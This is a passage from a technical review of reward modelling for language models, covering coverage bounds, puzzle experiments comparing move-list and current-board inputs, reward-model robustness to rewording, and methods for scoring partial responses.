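I think the practical problem is smaller than one would expect from the number of labels. With $\eta=0.9$ and $\Delta^2=0.1$, a choice made 110 steps before the end changes the probability of success by less than 0.1 percentage points. A learner that can't judge this choice therefore loses little by getting it wrong, although many such losses could add up. The bound also assumes that the test uses only the final labels, whereas a reward model can read the steps in between.

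### What a pretrained model changes

The exponential lower bounds describe worst cases, in which the learner has to search for a success with no information about where to find one. A pretrained language model starts with some information, because it already gives plausible responses much higher probability than random strings.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the pretrained model is correct with probability $p$. Keeping only its correct responses, in their original proportions, gives a policy that is always correct and makes each of those responses $1/p$ times as likely as before. If $p=0.05$, the coverage is 20, whether the responses have 100 tokens or 10,000. The target policy can keep all the correct wordings, so its coverage depends on how often the model is correct, not on how many texts are possible.

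The usual penalty for drifting from the original model also limits coverage. With penalty strength $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no response becomes more than $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is about 22,000, regardless of response length.

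But the penalty can keep coverage low by preventing the model from improving. If the pretrained model succeeds once in a billion attempts, multiplying that chance by 22,000 gives a success rate of only 0.002%. Yuan and Xie cite a related 2025 lower bound by Foster and colleagues. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy under the penalty grows at least in proportion to the smaller of the coverage and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Pretraining therefore helps most on tasks that the model can already sometimes do.

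The 80-million ratio also applies to a fixed dataset, whereas PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the policy they are training, so their data change as the policy improves. If the model's success rate rises from 5% to 50% and then to nearly 100%, the coverage needed is about 10 for the first stage and 2 for the second. Sampling from the updated policy doesn't help with a lock that gives no clicks, because the first stage of improvement never begins.

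### What a restricted reward class changes

The whole-response ratio is also pessimistic because it allows for a reward function that is accurate on almost every response in the data and badly wrong on one rare response. If the learner can rule out such functions, coverage can matter much less. Ren and Xie note that we can replace the ratio with a measure based only on errors the candidate functions can make.

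Any error in the learned reward for the ten-item checklist is an error in its ten weights. If each item appears independently in half of the responses in the data, the squared error on any possible response is at most 11 times the average squared error on the data. This bound holds even for a response that the new policy writes 80 million times as often as the old one did, because its items have all appeared many times in other responses.

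A restricted class also reduces the number of candidates. In Jia and colleagues' bound, a billion candidate reward functions contribute a factor of only $\ln 10^9 \approx 21$. But a neural reward model is far less restricted than a checklist. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, whose logarithm is about $10^{10}$. Counting candidates therefore gives no useful guarantee for such a network at ordinary dataset sizes. The network's accuracy on new prefixes depends on which settings training tends to find.

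## Does a history-sized state make learning generalize worse?

A history-sized state can make learning generalize worse if the network fails to learn that different prefixes call for the same action or deserve the same score. Part of the evidence comes from puzzles, where language models given the current board often did much better than models given a list of moves. The rest comes from tests of whether rewording a response changes a reward model's output.

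### Different histories, same board

If an agent starts a Sudoku with six empty cells and makes only correct moves, the current board depends only on which cells it has filled, so there are $2^6 - 1 = 63$ possible unfinished boards. A list of moves also records the order in which it filled them, and 1,237 different lists lead to those 63 boards. With ten empty cells, there would be 1,023 unfinished boards and more than six million lists.

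When the state is the board, anything the agent learns after filling cell A and then cell B also applies after B and then A, because the input is identical. If the state is instead the list of moves, the two inputs differ, and the agent has to learn from data that the same next move is right for both. A table with one entry per list could never learn this. A neural network can, because it uses the same parameters for every input, but the definition of the state doesn't guarantee that it will.

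The same difficulty arises with text. A response that gives a museum's opening hours and then its ticket price usually deserves the same score as one that gives the price first. A reward model trained on annotators' approval of one order still has to learn to score the other just as highly.

### Three ways to show a puzzle to a language model

Yuan and Xie, whose bounds and combination lock appeared in the previous section, ran their main experiments on three puzzles. Besides Sudoku, they used Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between some cells, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a separate copy for each puzzle and each of three input formats:

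- The move list contains the starting board and every move since.
- The current board contains nothing else.
- The full record contains every earlier board and move, followed by the current board.

The starting board and the moves determine the current board, so the reward for solving the puzzle is Markovian in all three formats.

Each model first learned from a few thousand worked examples and then trained with GRPO on 6,000 to 10,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The real puzzle program supplied the boards during GRPO training, but at test time they came from a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B. This copy had learned to predict the next board from the current board and a move, using 91,000 to 174,000 examples for each type of puzzle.

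Yuan and Xie also required the models to output only their next move, without reasoning. When they let Qwen3-4B reason, it worked out future boards in its own text, which would have made the formats less distinct.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, out of 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. The first number in each cell is for puzzles like those in training, and the second is for harder ones. The harder Sudokus, for instance, had ten empty squares instead of six, and the harder Sokoban puzzles needed at least 12 to 14 moves instead of 6 to 10.

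| Model and puzzle | Move list | Full record | Current board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 / 69.2 | 91.1 / 71.2 | 97.1 / 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 / 0.0 | 57.4 / 30.2 | 76.1 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 / 0.0 | 44.4 / 16.9 | 75.0 / 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 / 0.0 | 83.0 / 57.1 | 86.0 / 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 20.4 | 89.7 / 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 / 24.9 | 67.4 / 25.2 | 79.8 / 28.3 |

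The current board worked better than the move list as input in every comparison. Much of the improvement came from adding the board, and removing the history usually improved results further. Yuan and Xie suggest that the old boards and moves are redundant and may lead the model to learn accidental correlations.

The results on harder puzzles are weaker evidence about generalization than they seem. All four zeros on harder puzzles in the move-list column come from models that couldn't solve the training puzzles, so they wouldn't solve harder ones either. In the two remaining cases, the move-list model had learned the training puzzles. On Sudoku, Qwen3-4B kept 74% of its success rate on harder puzzles with the move list and 80% with the current board. On Futoshiki, Qwen2.5-3B kept 41% with the move list and 35% with the current board. So the move list mainly prevented the models from learning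 the training puzzles.

### Was the problem generalization or exploration?

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. After the worked examples, Qwen3-4B solved about 0.1% of its Futoshiki attempts even with the current board. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts contains a success, so a small early advantage could decide whether learning starts. But an early advantage can't be the whole explanation. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B solved Sokoban more often with the move list (0.5%) than with the current board (0.2%). Afterwards, it solved 1.0% of attempts with the move list and 89.7% with the current board.

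To isolate generalization, Yuan and Xie ran a control in which the model didn't need to stumble on a solution. They skipped the worked examples and replaced GRPO's estimate of how good each response was with a signal computed from the puzzle's rules, which they call the optimal advantage. In Sudoku and Futoshiki, the signal is 0 for a move that can still lead to the solution and −1 for any other. In Sokoban, it is

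$$0.5^{\,n'-1} - 0.5^{\,n-1},$$

where $n$ and $n'$ are the fewest moves needed to finish before and after the move. The signal is positive for a move that makes progress and negative for one that leads further from the solution. Sokoban was still too hard for the untrained models, so this control used puzzles that needed only two to four moves.

| Model and puzzle, with the true signal for each move | Move list | Full record | Current board |
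|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 90.8 | 94.0 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, easier Sokoban | 18.2 | 19.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 54.8 | 51.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 28.9 | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easier Sokoban | 0.2 | 0.2 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 44.1 | 51.9 | 54.2 |

Training still worked better with the current board than with the move list every time, and Yuan and Xie attribute the remaining gap mainly to generalization. But for Qwen3-4B on Futoshiki, the gap shrank from 75 points to 10. I think most of that original gap came from poor exploration and from not knowing which moves had mattered, although skipping the worked examples may also have affected the comparison. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gaps on Sudoku and Sokoban remained very large.

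On Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B did no better with the full record than with the move list, even though the full record included the current board. A network can therefore have a sufficient state in its input and still fail to learn to ignore the rest. Yuan and Xie also took Qwen3-4B models trained on the full record and deleted everything except the current board. Success fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku and from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. When they kept the history and deleted the current board, success was below 2% on all three puzzles. They conclude that the models relied mainly on the current board. The drop after deleting the history suggests that the models still treated the same board differently depending on what came before it, although the unfamiliar input format probably hurt them too.

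More demonstrations can teach a model which histories are equivalent. When Yuan and Xie varied the number of demonstrations for Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku, the model given the full record eventually matched the one given the current board, but the model given the move list never did. Even with all the demonstrations, the move-list model earned less reward after reinforcement learning than the current-board model had earned with 43% of them.

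### Learning from examples alone

A reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled responses and doesn't have to find good ones itself. The closest comparison is therefore an experiment in which Yuan and Xie used worked examples, about 18,000 to 32,000 per puzzle, without reinforcement learning.

Discarding the history mattered much less in this setting. Qwen3-4B got similar results with the full record and with only the current board, both on Sokoban (53.6% and 56.2%) and on Futoshiki (61.0% and 62.5%). Qwen2.5-3B did better with the full record on Sudoku and Futoshiki but worse on Sokoban.

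Having the board in the input still made a large difference on Sokoban, where Qwen3-4B solved 2.2% of attempts with the move list and 56.2% with the current board. On Futoshiki, it solved 57.9% with the move list and 62.5% with the board. The gap is probably smaller because a Futoshiki move just fills a cell, so the model can read the current board off the list. In Sokoban, it has to replay every move to work out where the player and the boxes are.

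The Futoshiki result also shows that Qwen3-4B could play well from a move list. It reached 57.9% after training on enough examples, but only 0.1% after shorter training on them followed by reinforcement learning. The network could therefore represent a good policy despite the size of the state, but reinforcement learning didn't find one.

These experiments tested models that choose moves, which is a different task from a reward model's. The ban on reasoning also kept the models from writing the current state into their own text, which is one of the main ways a language model can handle a long history. Each puzzle has a known compact state that a program can compute, but nobody knows what the equivalent state would be for an essay or a piece of advice.

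### Rewording a response

If a reward model has learned which texts are equivalent, its score should stay about the same when a response is reworded without changing its meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark, RewardBench, in December 2024. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to these items, including paraphrases, typos, extra spaces and changes to code layout.

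Some transformations could justify a lower score, such as wrapping a response in rows of quotation marks, which keeps its meaning but makes it look worse. Wu and colleagues therefore changed both responses, usually in the same way, and checked whether the reward model still preferred the better one. For the paraphrases, they had Llama-3-70B reword the prompt and both responses. In one example, "Dolphin and shark" became "Shark and dolphin".

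The table gives the percentage of pairs that three of the reward models ranked correctly before and after a change. The first two models output a score for each response, and the third is a language model that reads both responses and picks one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
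| One word deleted | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Translation into Spanish and back, five times | 90 → 75 | 88 → 74 | 92 → 79 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "Bad" comments on good code, "good" on bad code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

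Small changes to spacing had little effect on the reward models, but they lost 8 to 16 points after a paraphrase. Swapping in lookalike letters, which a person would barely notice, brought two of the three models to within ten points of chance and the third almost to chance.

In RewardBench, every correct mathematics solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it lowered the accuracy of two models, reducing the scores of correct solutions and raising those of incorrect ones. This suggests that these models had partly learned to reward the box. Misleading code comments also caused large drops in accuracy. These drops came from the difference between the two programs' comments, because accuracy hardly changed when Wu and colleagues wrote "bad" after every line of both programs.

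Accuracy can hide some of the changes. If it falls from 91% to 75%, at least 16% of the rankings have changed, or more if some wrong rankings became right. Wu and colleagues also found transformations that barely affected the rankings but changed the scores a lot. These score changes matter because reinforcement learning usually trains on the scores.

But the paraphrase results may overstate the problem. Wu and colleagues checked some paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable, but they couldn't guarantee the meaning stayed the same. A paraphrase can also change the quality of a response. If annotators preferred one response because the other was clumsy, a fluent rewording of both could remove the reason for the preference.

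*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids that problem by keeping the responses fixed and rewording only the prompt. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items. Each item has four responses in different styles and, for each response, a prompt that asks for that style, in three wordings. A reward model counts as consistent only if it ranks all four responses in the same order for every wording. Zhou and Li report that models that output a score tended to combine accuracy with consistency better than language models acting as judges. Even so, the best reward model picked the right response out of four only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

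Their benchmark also shows that two responses with the same meaning can deserve different rewards. In one item, about what armed robbery is, a formal one-sentence answer suits a user who wants a legal definition, and a long, casual answer suits someone preparing a safety talk for teenagers. A reward model has to learn which differences matter for a given prompt, so one that grouped responses purely by their content would do badly.

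Similar problems appear in other kinds of reward model. *EST-PRM* (2026) found that reward models which score each step of a solution were highly sensitive to changes such as extra steps that only restate earlier ones. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge recorded behaviour using a written instruction. General-purpose models often changed their verdict on the same behaviour when the instruction was reworded, but two models trained specifically to give rewards were much more consistent.

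### Teaching the equivalence

If a network doesn't learn by itself that two wordings are equivalent, a developer can add this to the training objective. Wu and colleagues paraphrased every response $y$ in a training set to get $\tilde y$, and then minimized

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human score. The first term makes the reward model match that score, and the second penalizes it for scoring the paraphrase differently. They set $\alpha$ to 10 in most of their experiments.

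On ordinary conversations, this reduced the average drop across all transformations from 15.3 points to 7.9, and the drop for paraphrases from 5.0 to 1.4. On conversations chosen to be difficult, the drop for paraphrases hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4), while the drop for the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Surprisingly, training on paraphrases helped more with typos and odd formatting than with paraphrases themselves. Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same human score helped less overall.

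The penalty can reduce accuracy, because a model that gives every response the same score would satisfy it perfectly. Accuracy on the original conversations fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, and on safety questions the new model was less accurate than the standard one even after the transformations. But the new model was more useful for choosing responses. When each model picked the best of 64, a language-model judge preferred the new model's choice in up to 59% of cases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same transformations to compare other training methods on reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

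### What pretraining already groups together

A reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text, so it doesn't have to learn from annotators that "shark and dolphin" means the same as "dolphin and shark". If the pretrained network turns the two phrases into similar internal vectors, the reward model will give them similar scores.

In the standard design, the score is $r = u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the internal vector at the last token and $u$ contains the weights of the extra layer. If two responses have vectors $h$ and $h'$, then

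$$|r - r'| \le \|u\|\,\|h - h'\|,$$

so nearby vectors must have similar scores unless the weights are large. What the model learns also transfers. Suppose that training adjusts only $u$, and that one step uses a chosen response with vector $h_c$ and a rejected one with vector $h_r$. The step changes the score of any other response in proportion to $h \cdot (h_c - h_r)$. A paraphrase of the chosen response therefore gains almost as much as the response itself, although the model has never seen it. In effect, the pretrained network supplies an approximate grouping of prefixes.

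*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. It compares the standard reward model with the DPO reward, which is computed from token probabilities. Both can use the same network, training data and loss, and both read the whole prefix. They differ only in how they compute the score.

Their analysis of training shows that the standard design relies mainly on a response's internal vector, whereas the DPO reward is more sensitive to the exact tokens. Raising the DPO reward of one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it. They also prove that in some simple settings the DPO reward can't generalize to tokens missing from the training data, while the standard design can if the internal vectors are well organized.

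In experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the standard design and the DPO reward were trained on the same comparisons, then tested on versions with paraphrased or translated responses. The standard design was more accurate in most of these tests. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the DPO reward did about as well or better. The standard design was also often more accurate on unaltered test responses from the original dataset, so its advantage isn't limited to changes of wording.

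A network can learn to judge responses without learning to write them. This counts against another explanation some researchers had suggested, that the DPO reward is harder to learn because the same network must also learn to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with a graph problem in which the correct response is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The DPO reward recognized correct routes in 99.3% of test cases, slightly more than the standard design, even though the same network couldn't produce a single correct route.

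Both designs have the same state, so its size can't explain why one handles rewording better. The standard design is still sensitive to rewording, though. Most of the models in *reWordBench* use this kind of score, and they lost about 8 to 16 points after a paraphrase. Pretraining leads the reward model to give similar scores to many equivalent texts, but the remaining differences change a noticeable share of its rankings.

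All these tests compare complete responses, whereas prefix equivalence depends on every possible continuation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a closer test, based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for models that generate sequences. The test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. For a reward model, we could reword the first half of a response, add the same endings to the original and reworded versions, and compare the final scores. The scores might match with ordinary endings but differ with an ending that quotes the first half.

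## Can a reward model trained on whole responses score an unfinished one?

A reward model trained only on whole responses will still output a number for an unfinished one, but its training doesn't determine what that number should be. In practice, the number often correlates with the finished response's score, and more strongly as the text gets longer.

Treating the whole prefix as the state makes the terminal reward Markovian, but it doesn't help score an unfinished response. The reward is zero at every step before the last token, however good or bad the response is so far. To judge a half-written response, a developer needs a forecast of its final reward.

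One use for such a forecast is reward-guided text generation, which steers a language model without retraining it. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens, appends each to the prefix and scores the results. In ARGS, a method from 2024, the token $a$ after the prefix $s$ gets the score

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + w\, r(s,a),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the unmodified language model, $r(s,a)$ is the reward model's output for the prefix with $a$ appended, and $w$ sets the strength of the steering. ARGS takes $r$ from a reward model trained on complete responses, so it relies on scores for text that has no ending yet.

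### What the comparisons leave open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on whole responses may assign any value to a partial one. They write each prefix's score as the sum of its tokens' rewards, which gives one equation per prefix. Training determines only the scores of complete responses, so there are more unknowns than equations. As with the telescoping sums above, changing a partial response's score only moves reward between tokens, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same.

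Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, and it doesn't. Annotators compare "No, closed" with "Yes, open" and prefer "No, closed". If each word is a token, all three of these reward models fit the comparison equally well, with a loss of about 0.13:

| Reward model | "No" | "Yes" | "No, closed" | "Yes, open" | Chance that guided text starts with "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero until the end | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
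| Early and correct | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| Early and wrong | −5 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0.005% |

The last column assumes that $w=1$ and that the language model alone is equally likely to start with either word. Rashid and colleagues use the zero-until-the-end case as an example. In that case, guidance affects only the choice of the last token. The early-and-wrong model is worse because it almost always leads to "Yes", after which the better response is no longer possible.

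### Three numbers for one prefix

"The reward of a prefix" can mean at least three things. Suppose a user asks a language model how much money a museum kept after it sold 17 tickets at 6 euros each and refunded 20 euros. So far the model has written "17 × 6 = 102." It can finish with "102 − 20 = 82", which is correct and earns a reward of 1, or with "102 + 20 = 122", which earns 0. It writes the correct ending 30% of the time.

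| Quantity | At this prefix | If the model chose the correct ending 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward so far | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix value | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Correctness label for the step | Correct | Correct |

The prefix value depends on the policy that writes the rest, so it means little unless that policy is stated, whereas the step's label depends only on the arithmetic. A wrong step can also have a high prefix value. If the better model writes "17 × 6 = 112" but corrects the error 80% of the time, and then reaches the right answer 90% of the time, as before, the prefix value is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ even though the step is labeled "incorrect".

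A reward model trained on whole responses need not output any of these. It may score the prefix as if it were a short but complete response. "17 × 6 = 102." would then get a low score for not answering the question, even if it is a promising start.

### How well do partial scores predict final ones?

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely scores for partial responses match final scores, using one reward model, a DeBERTa network of 0.3 billion parameters trained on human preferences. Llama-3.1-8B responded to 50 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, writing up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. The correlation between the partial score and the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there are no ties, partial scores put about 71% of pairs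 of responses in the same order as final scores after one block, and 92% after three.

The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because three blocks are 96 tokens, at least three quarters of the finished text. The figures also seem to pool different prompts, so some of the correlation may come from prompts whose responses score badly throughout. That part doesn't help in choosing between two continuations of the same prompt. But the 0.51 after 32 tokens isn't necessarily a fault in the reward model, since even a perfect forecaster can't know which ending a language model will sample.

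A better test is whether partial scores help choose which continuation to keep. Quamar and colleagues sampled several candidates for each block, kept the one with the highest partial score and continued from it, sampling more candidates for the early blocks. They compared this search with generating 30 whole responses and keeping the best, using the same number of tokens. On the same dataset, GPT-4.1 judged the results of each method against ordinary responses from the language model that generated them. The block-by-block search had a higher win rate for all eight language models, by 1 to 12 percentage points. For example, its win rate with Llama-3.1-8B was 78%, compared with 69% for the best of 30. The partial scores must have carried useful information about these short responses.

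Rashid and colleagues found less encouraging results when they compared a reward model's choices with people's. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts and cut most of them short. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them 50% of the time when a quarter of the text was visible, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% for full summaries. But each length had only about ten pairs, fewer after excluding ties. Random guessing would agree with people on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time, so the test is too small to show much.

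The theorem and the correlations are compatible. The theorem covers only what the training loss rules out, and it assumes that a reward model can score each text independently of the others. A real network computes all its scores with the same parameters, starting from a pretrained model that already gives similar texts similar internal vectors. To output zero until the end, it would have to learn to ignore every feature it has detected in the text until the last token, and the loss doesn't favor doing so. A prefix also looks much like a short response, and training includes short responses. Partial scores will therefore often be sensible, but a developer has to check this for each reward model and each kind of task, because correlations on short chat responses are weak evidence about, for example, a long proof that fails in its last line.

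### Giving every prefix the final label

The simplest remedy is to train on prefixes too. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, give every prefix of a training text the label of the whole text. If the text has $l$ tokens and the label $\hat r$, and $r_t$ is the model's prediction after $t$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}.$$

Later predictions count for more. In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

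When several training texts share a prefix, the prediction that minimizes this loss is a weighted average of their labels (a plain average if the texts are equally long). The model therefore learns the value of a prefix under the policy of whoever wrote the training texts. The method assumes that the language model will continue a prefix roughly as those writers did.

The assumption is easy to meet for toxicity, since an insult in the fifth word is still there at the end. Deng and Raffel trained a small GPT-2 reward model on two million comments with toxicity labels and used it to steer GPT-2 Large through continuations of up to 20 tokens. Without steering, 25.7% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25. Fairly strong steering reduced that share to 0.5% but made the text slightly less natural. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger language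 model, rose from 11.3 to 13.7. The strongest setting reduced the share to 0.1% but raised perplexity to 20.0.

Deng and Raffel also tried to get positive continuations of negative prompts. GPT-2 Large produced none without steering. With a middle steering setting, 44% of continuations were positive, about the same as after retraining the language model with PPO (43%). Steering multiplied the computation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but added only 3% for a language model with 65 billion parameters, because the reward model was much smaller than that language model.

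### Comparing prefixes in pairs

Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry loss but apply it to prefixes. If annotators preferred response $y_c$ to $y_r$, training also treats the first $i$ tokens of $y_c$ as better than the first $i$ tokens of $y_r$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{c,1:i}) - r(x, y_{r,1:i})\big).$$

They concede that people would find such fragments hard to compare, and they read the label as "this is the start of the response that won". The table compares their method with ARGS. A separate reward model trained on full responses scores the summaries and chat, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

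| Method | Summaries | Chat (UltraFeedback) | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −0.18 | 31.7 |
| ARGS, trained on whole responses | 1.57 | 0.01 | 29.4 |
| Trained on prefixes, highest-scoring token | 2.06 | 0.21 | 33.2 |
| Trained on prefixes, sampled token | 2.36 | 0.21 | not reported |
| Best of ten whole responses | 2.2 | 1.15 | not reported |

Training on prefixes helped, especially with summaries. But ARGS also did much better than no guidance on summaries, so its partial scores can't have been arbitrary. In translation it did worse than no guidance, though the standard errors of about 3.5 points are too large to tell whether the difference is real. For chat, picking the best of ten finished responses worked far better than any method that scored prefixes.

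*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects to an earlier method by most of the same researchers. Suppose the best response and two poor ones begin with opening A, while a middling response begins with opening B. The data contain three comparisons, in which the best response beats the middling one and the middling one beats each of the poor ones. Opening A wins one comparison in three, so training gives it a score about 0.69 below that of opening B, and guidance steers away from the best response.

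They make the same objection to controlled decoding, a method that trains a model to predict the prefix value under the original language model. In their example, opening A leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and opening B always leads to 4. The prefix value is 0 for A and 4 for B, although only A can lead to the best response.

Rashid and colleagues propose scoring a prefix by its best completion instead. They avoid searching every completion by training the reward model so that each prefix's score equals the highest score among its one-token extensions. The model also scores all possible next tokens at once, which cut the average time to write a summary from 19.4 seconds to 3.0.

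B is the better choice if the original language model will finish the text unaided, because A averages 0. A is better if the reward model will keep steering and its steering can reach the good ending. A best-completion score can also be too high for bad openings, because many of them could be followed by "That was wrong, here is the correct answer" and then an excellent response. A strict maximum over all texts would therefore hardly separate good openings from bad ones.

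The same example shows a gap in the theory behind pairwise training. The 2024 paper includes a lemma stating that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the difference between two prefix scores will exactly match how often responses with one opening beat responses with the other. Suppose a third opening, C, always leads to a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, responses from A beat those from B 44% of the time, B beats C 98% of the time, and A beats C 50% of the time. To match the first two rates, A's score must be 0.24 below B's, and B's must be 4 above C's. A's score is then 3.76 above C's, which predicts that A beats C 98% of the time instead of 50%. No set of scores fits all three rates, however flexible the network, so the lemma needs a further condition. In practice, the trained scores will be a compromise that depends on which pairs are common in the data.

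### Dividing up the final score

The attention method from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* can't score an unfinished response, because it works by dividing up the finished response's score, $r(x,y)$. Token $t$ gets $\alpha_t\, r(x,y)$, where the attention weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. This assumes that a token's attention weight reflects how much it contributed to the score. The weights are never negative, so every share has the same sign. If a response with one excellent sentence and one false one scores 2, and each sentence receives half of the attention, both get 1.

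Chan and colleagues compared this with the usual terminal reward and with an equal share for every token. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task | Attention shares | Equal shares | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

In dialogue, giving every token an equal share of the score achieved most of the improvement, even though equal shares don't indicate which tokens were good. Weighting the shares by attention made a clear difference only in the film reviews. The method can make training faster and steadier, but these results are weak evidence that it finds the tokens responsible for the score.

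### Labelling the steps

A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps, so its training includes unfinished responses. The method needs text that divides into steps and a standard for judging each one. Mathematical solutions usually have both, but it is hard to say what would make a single sentence in a condolence letter correct.

Quamar and colleagues used a process reward model with 7 billion parameters to guide a search for solutions to school mathematics problems. The search had a win rate of 77% with Mistral-7B, compared with 54% for the best of 30 whole responses. With the much weaker Pythia-6.9B, its win rate was 19%, compared with 22%. Good scores for partial solutions help little if the language model rarely writes a good next step.

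According to *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), process reward model scores are often biased. It is also hard to check whether a step deserves 0.6 or 0.7, but the location of the first error has a definite answer, and recent benchmarks test for it. The paper's method, VPPO, uses the process reward model only to find that error and calls everything before it the "good prefix".

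Of 3,000 failed solutions collected during training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems, then sampled 32 new continuations from each correct prefix in the failed solutions. On eight problems, all 32 original attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. This suggests that the prefixes were worth keeping, but the continuations also had many more chances to succeed, because 32 failures can supply up to 32 prefixes and so up to 1,024 further attempts.

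VPPO gives a correct solution a reward of 1 at its last token, as usual. A failed solution gets a smaller reward $\alpha$ at the end of its good prefix, or earlier within it. Suppose every solution in a group fails, each has a good prefix covering 34% of its tokens, and $\alpha = 0.5$. GRPO would provide no training signal from this group. Under VPPO, the average credit per token is $0.34 \times 0.5 = 0.17$. Subtracting this average gives tokens in the good prefix a weight of 0.33, which reinforces them, and later tokens a weight of −0.17, which discourages them. Liu and colleagues report that VPPO beat outcome-only training and two other uses of process reward models on several mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

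Like the attention shares, VPPO's reward depends on later text, so it is not Markovian even with the whole prefix as the state. If a model writes "17 × 6 = 102." and then makes a mistake that ruins the answer, the reward at the end of that first step is $\alpha$. If the model instead continues correctly to 82, the reward there is zero.

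## How does a causal transformer reward model compare with the recurrent reward models used in control?

A recurrent reward model compresses the past into a hidden state of fixed size and updates it at every step. A causal transformer reward model stores vectors for every earlier token and attends to them when it processes a new one. The recurrent model's hidden state is therefore meant to approximate the smallest sufficient state, while the transformer computes rewards from a state that grows with the history.

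Most direct comparisons of causal transformer and recurrent reward models use small networks trained from scratch on simulated robots. These comparisons show clearly how the designs differ, but they are weak evidence about which would make a better reward model for text.

### A hidden state that the agent can use

In control problems, the state often records only the present, so a reward that depends on the past is non-Markovian. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the reward depend on a hidden state $h$ as well:

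$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

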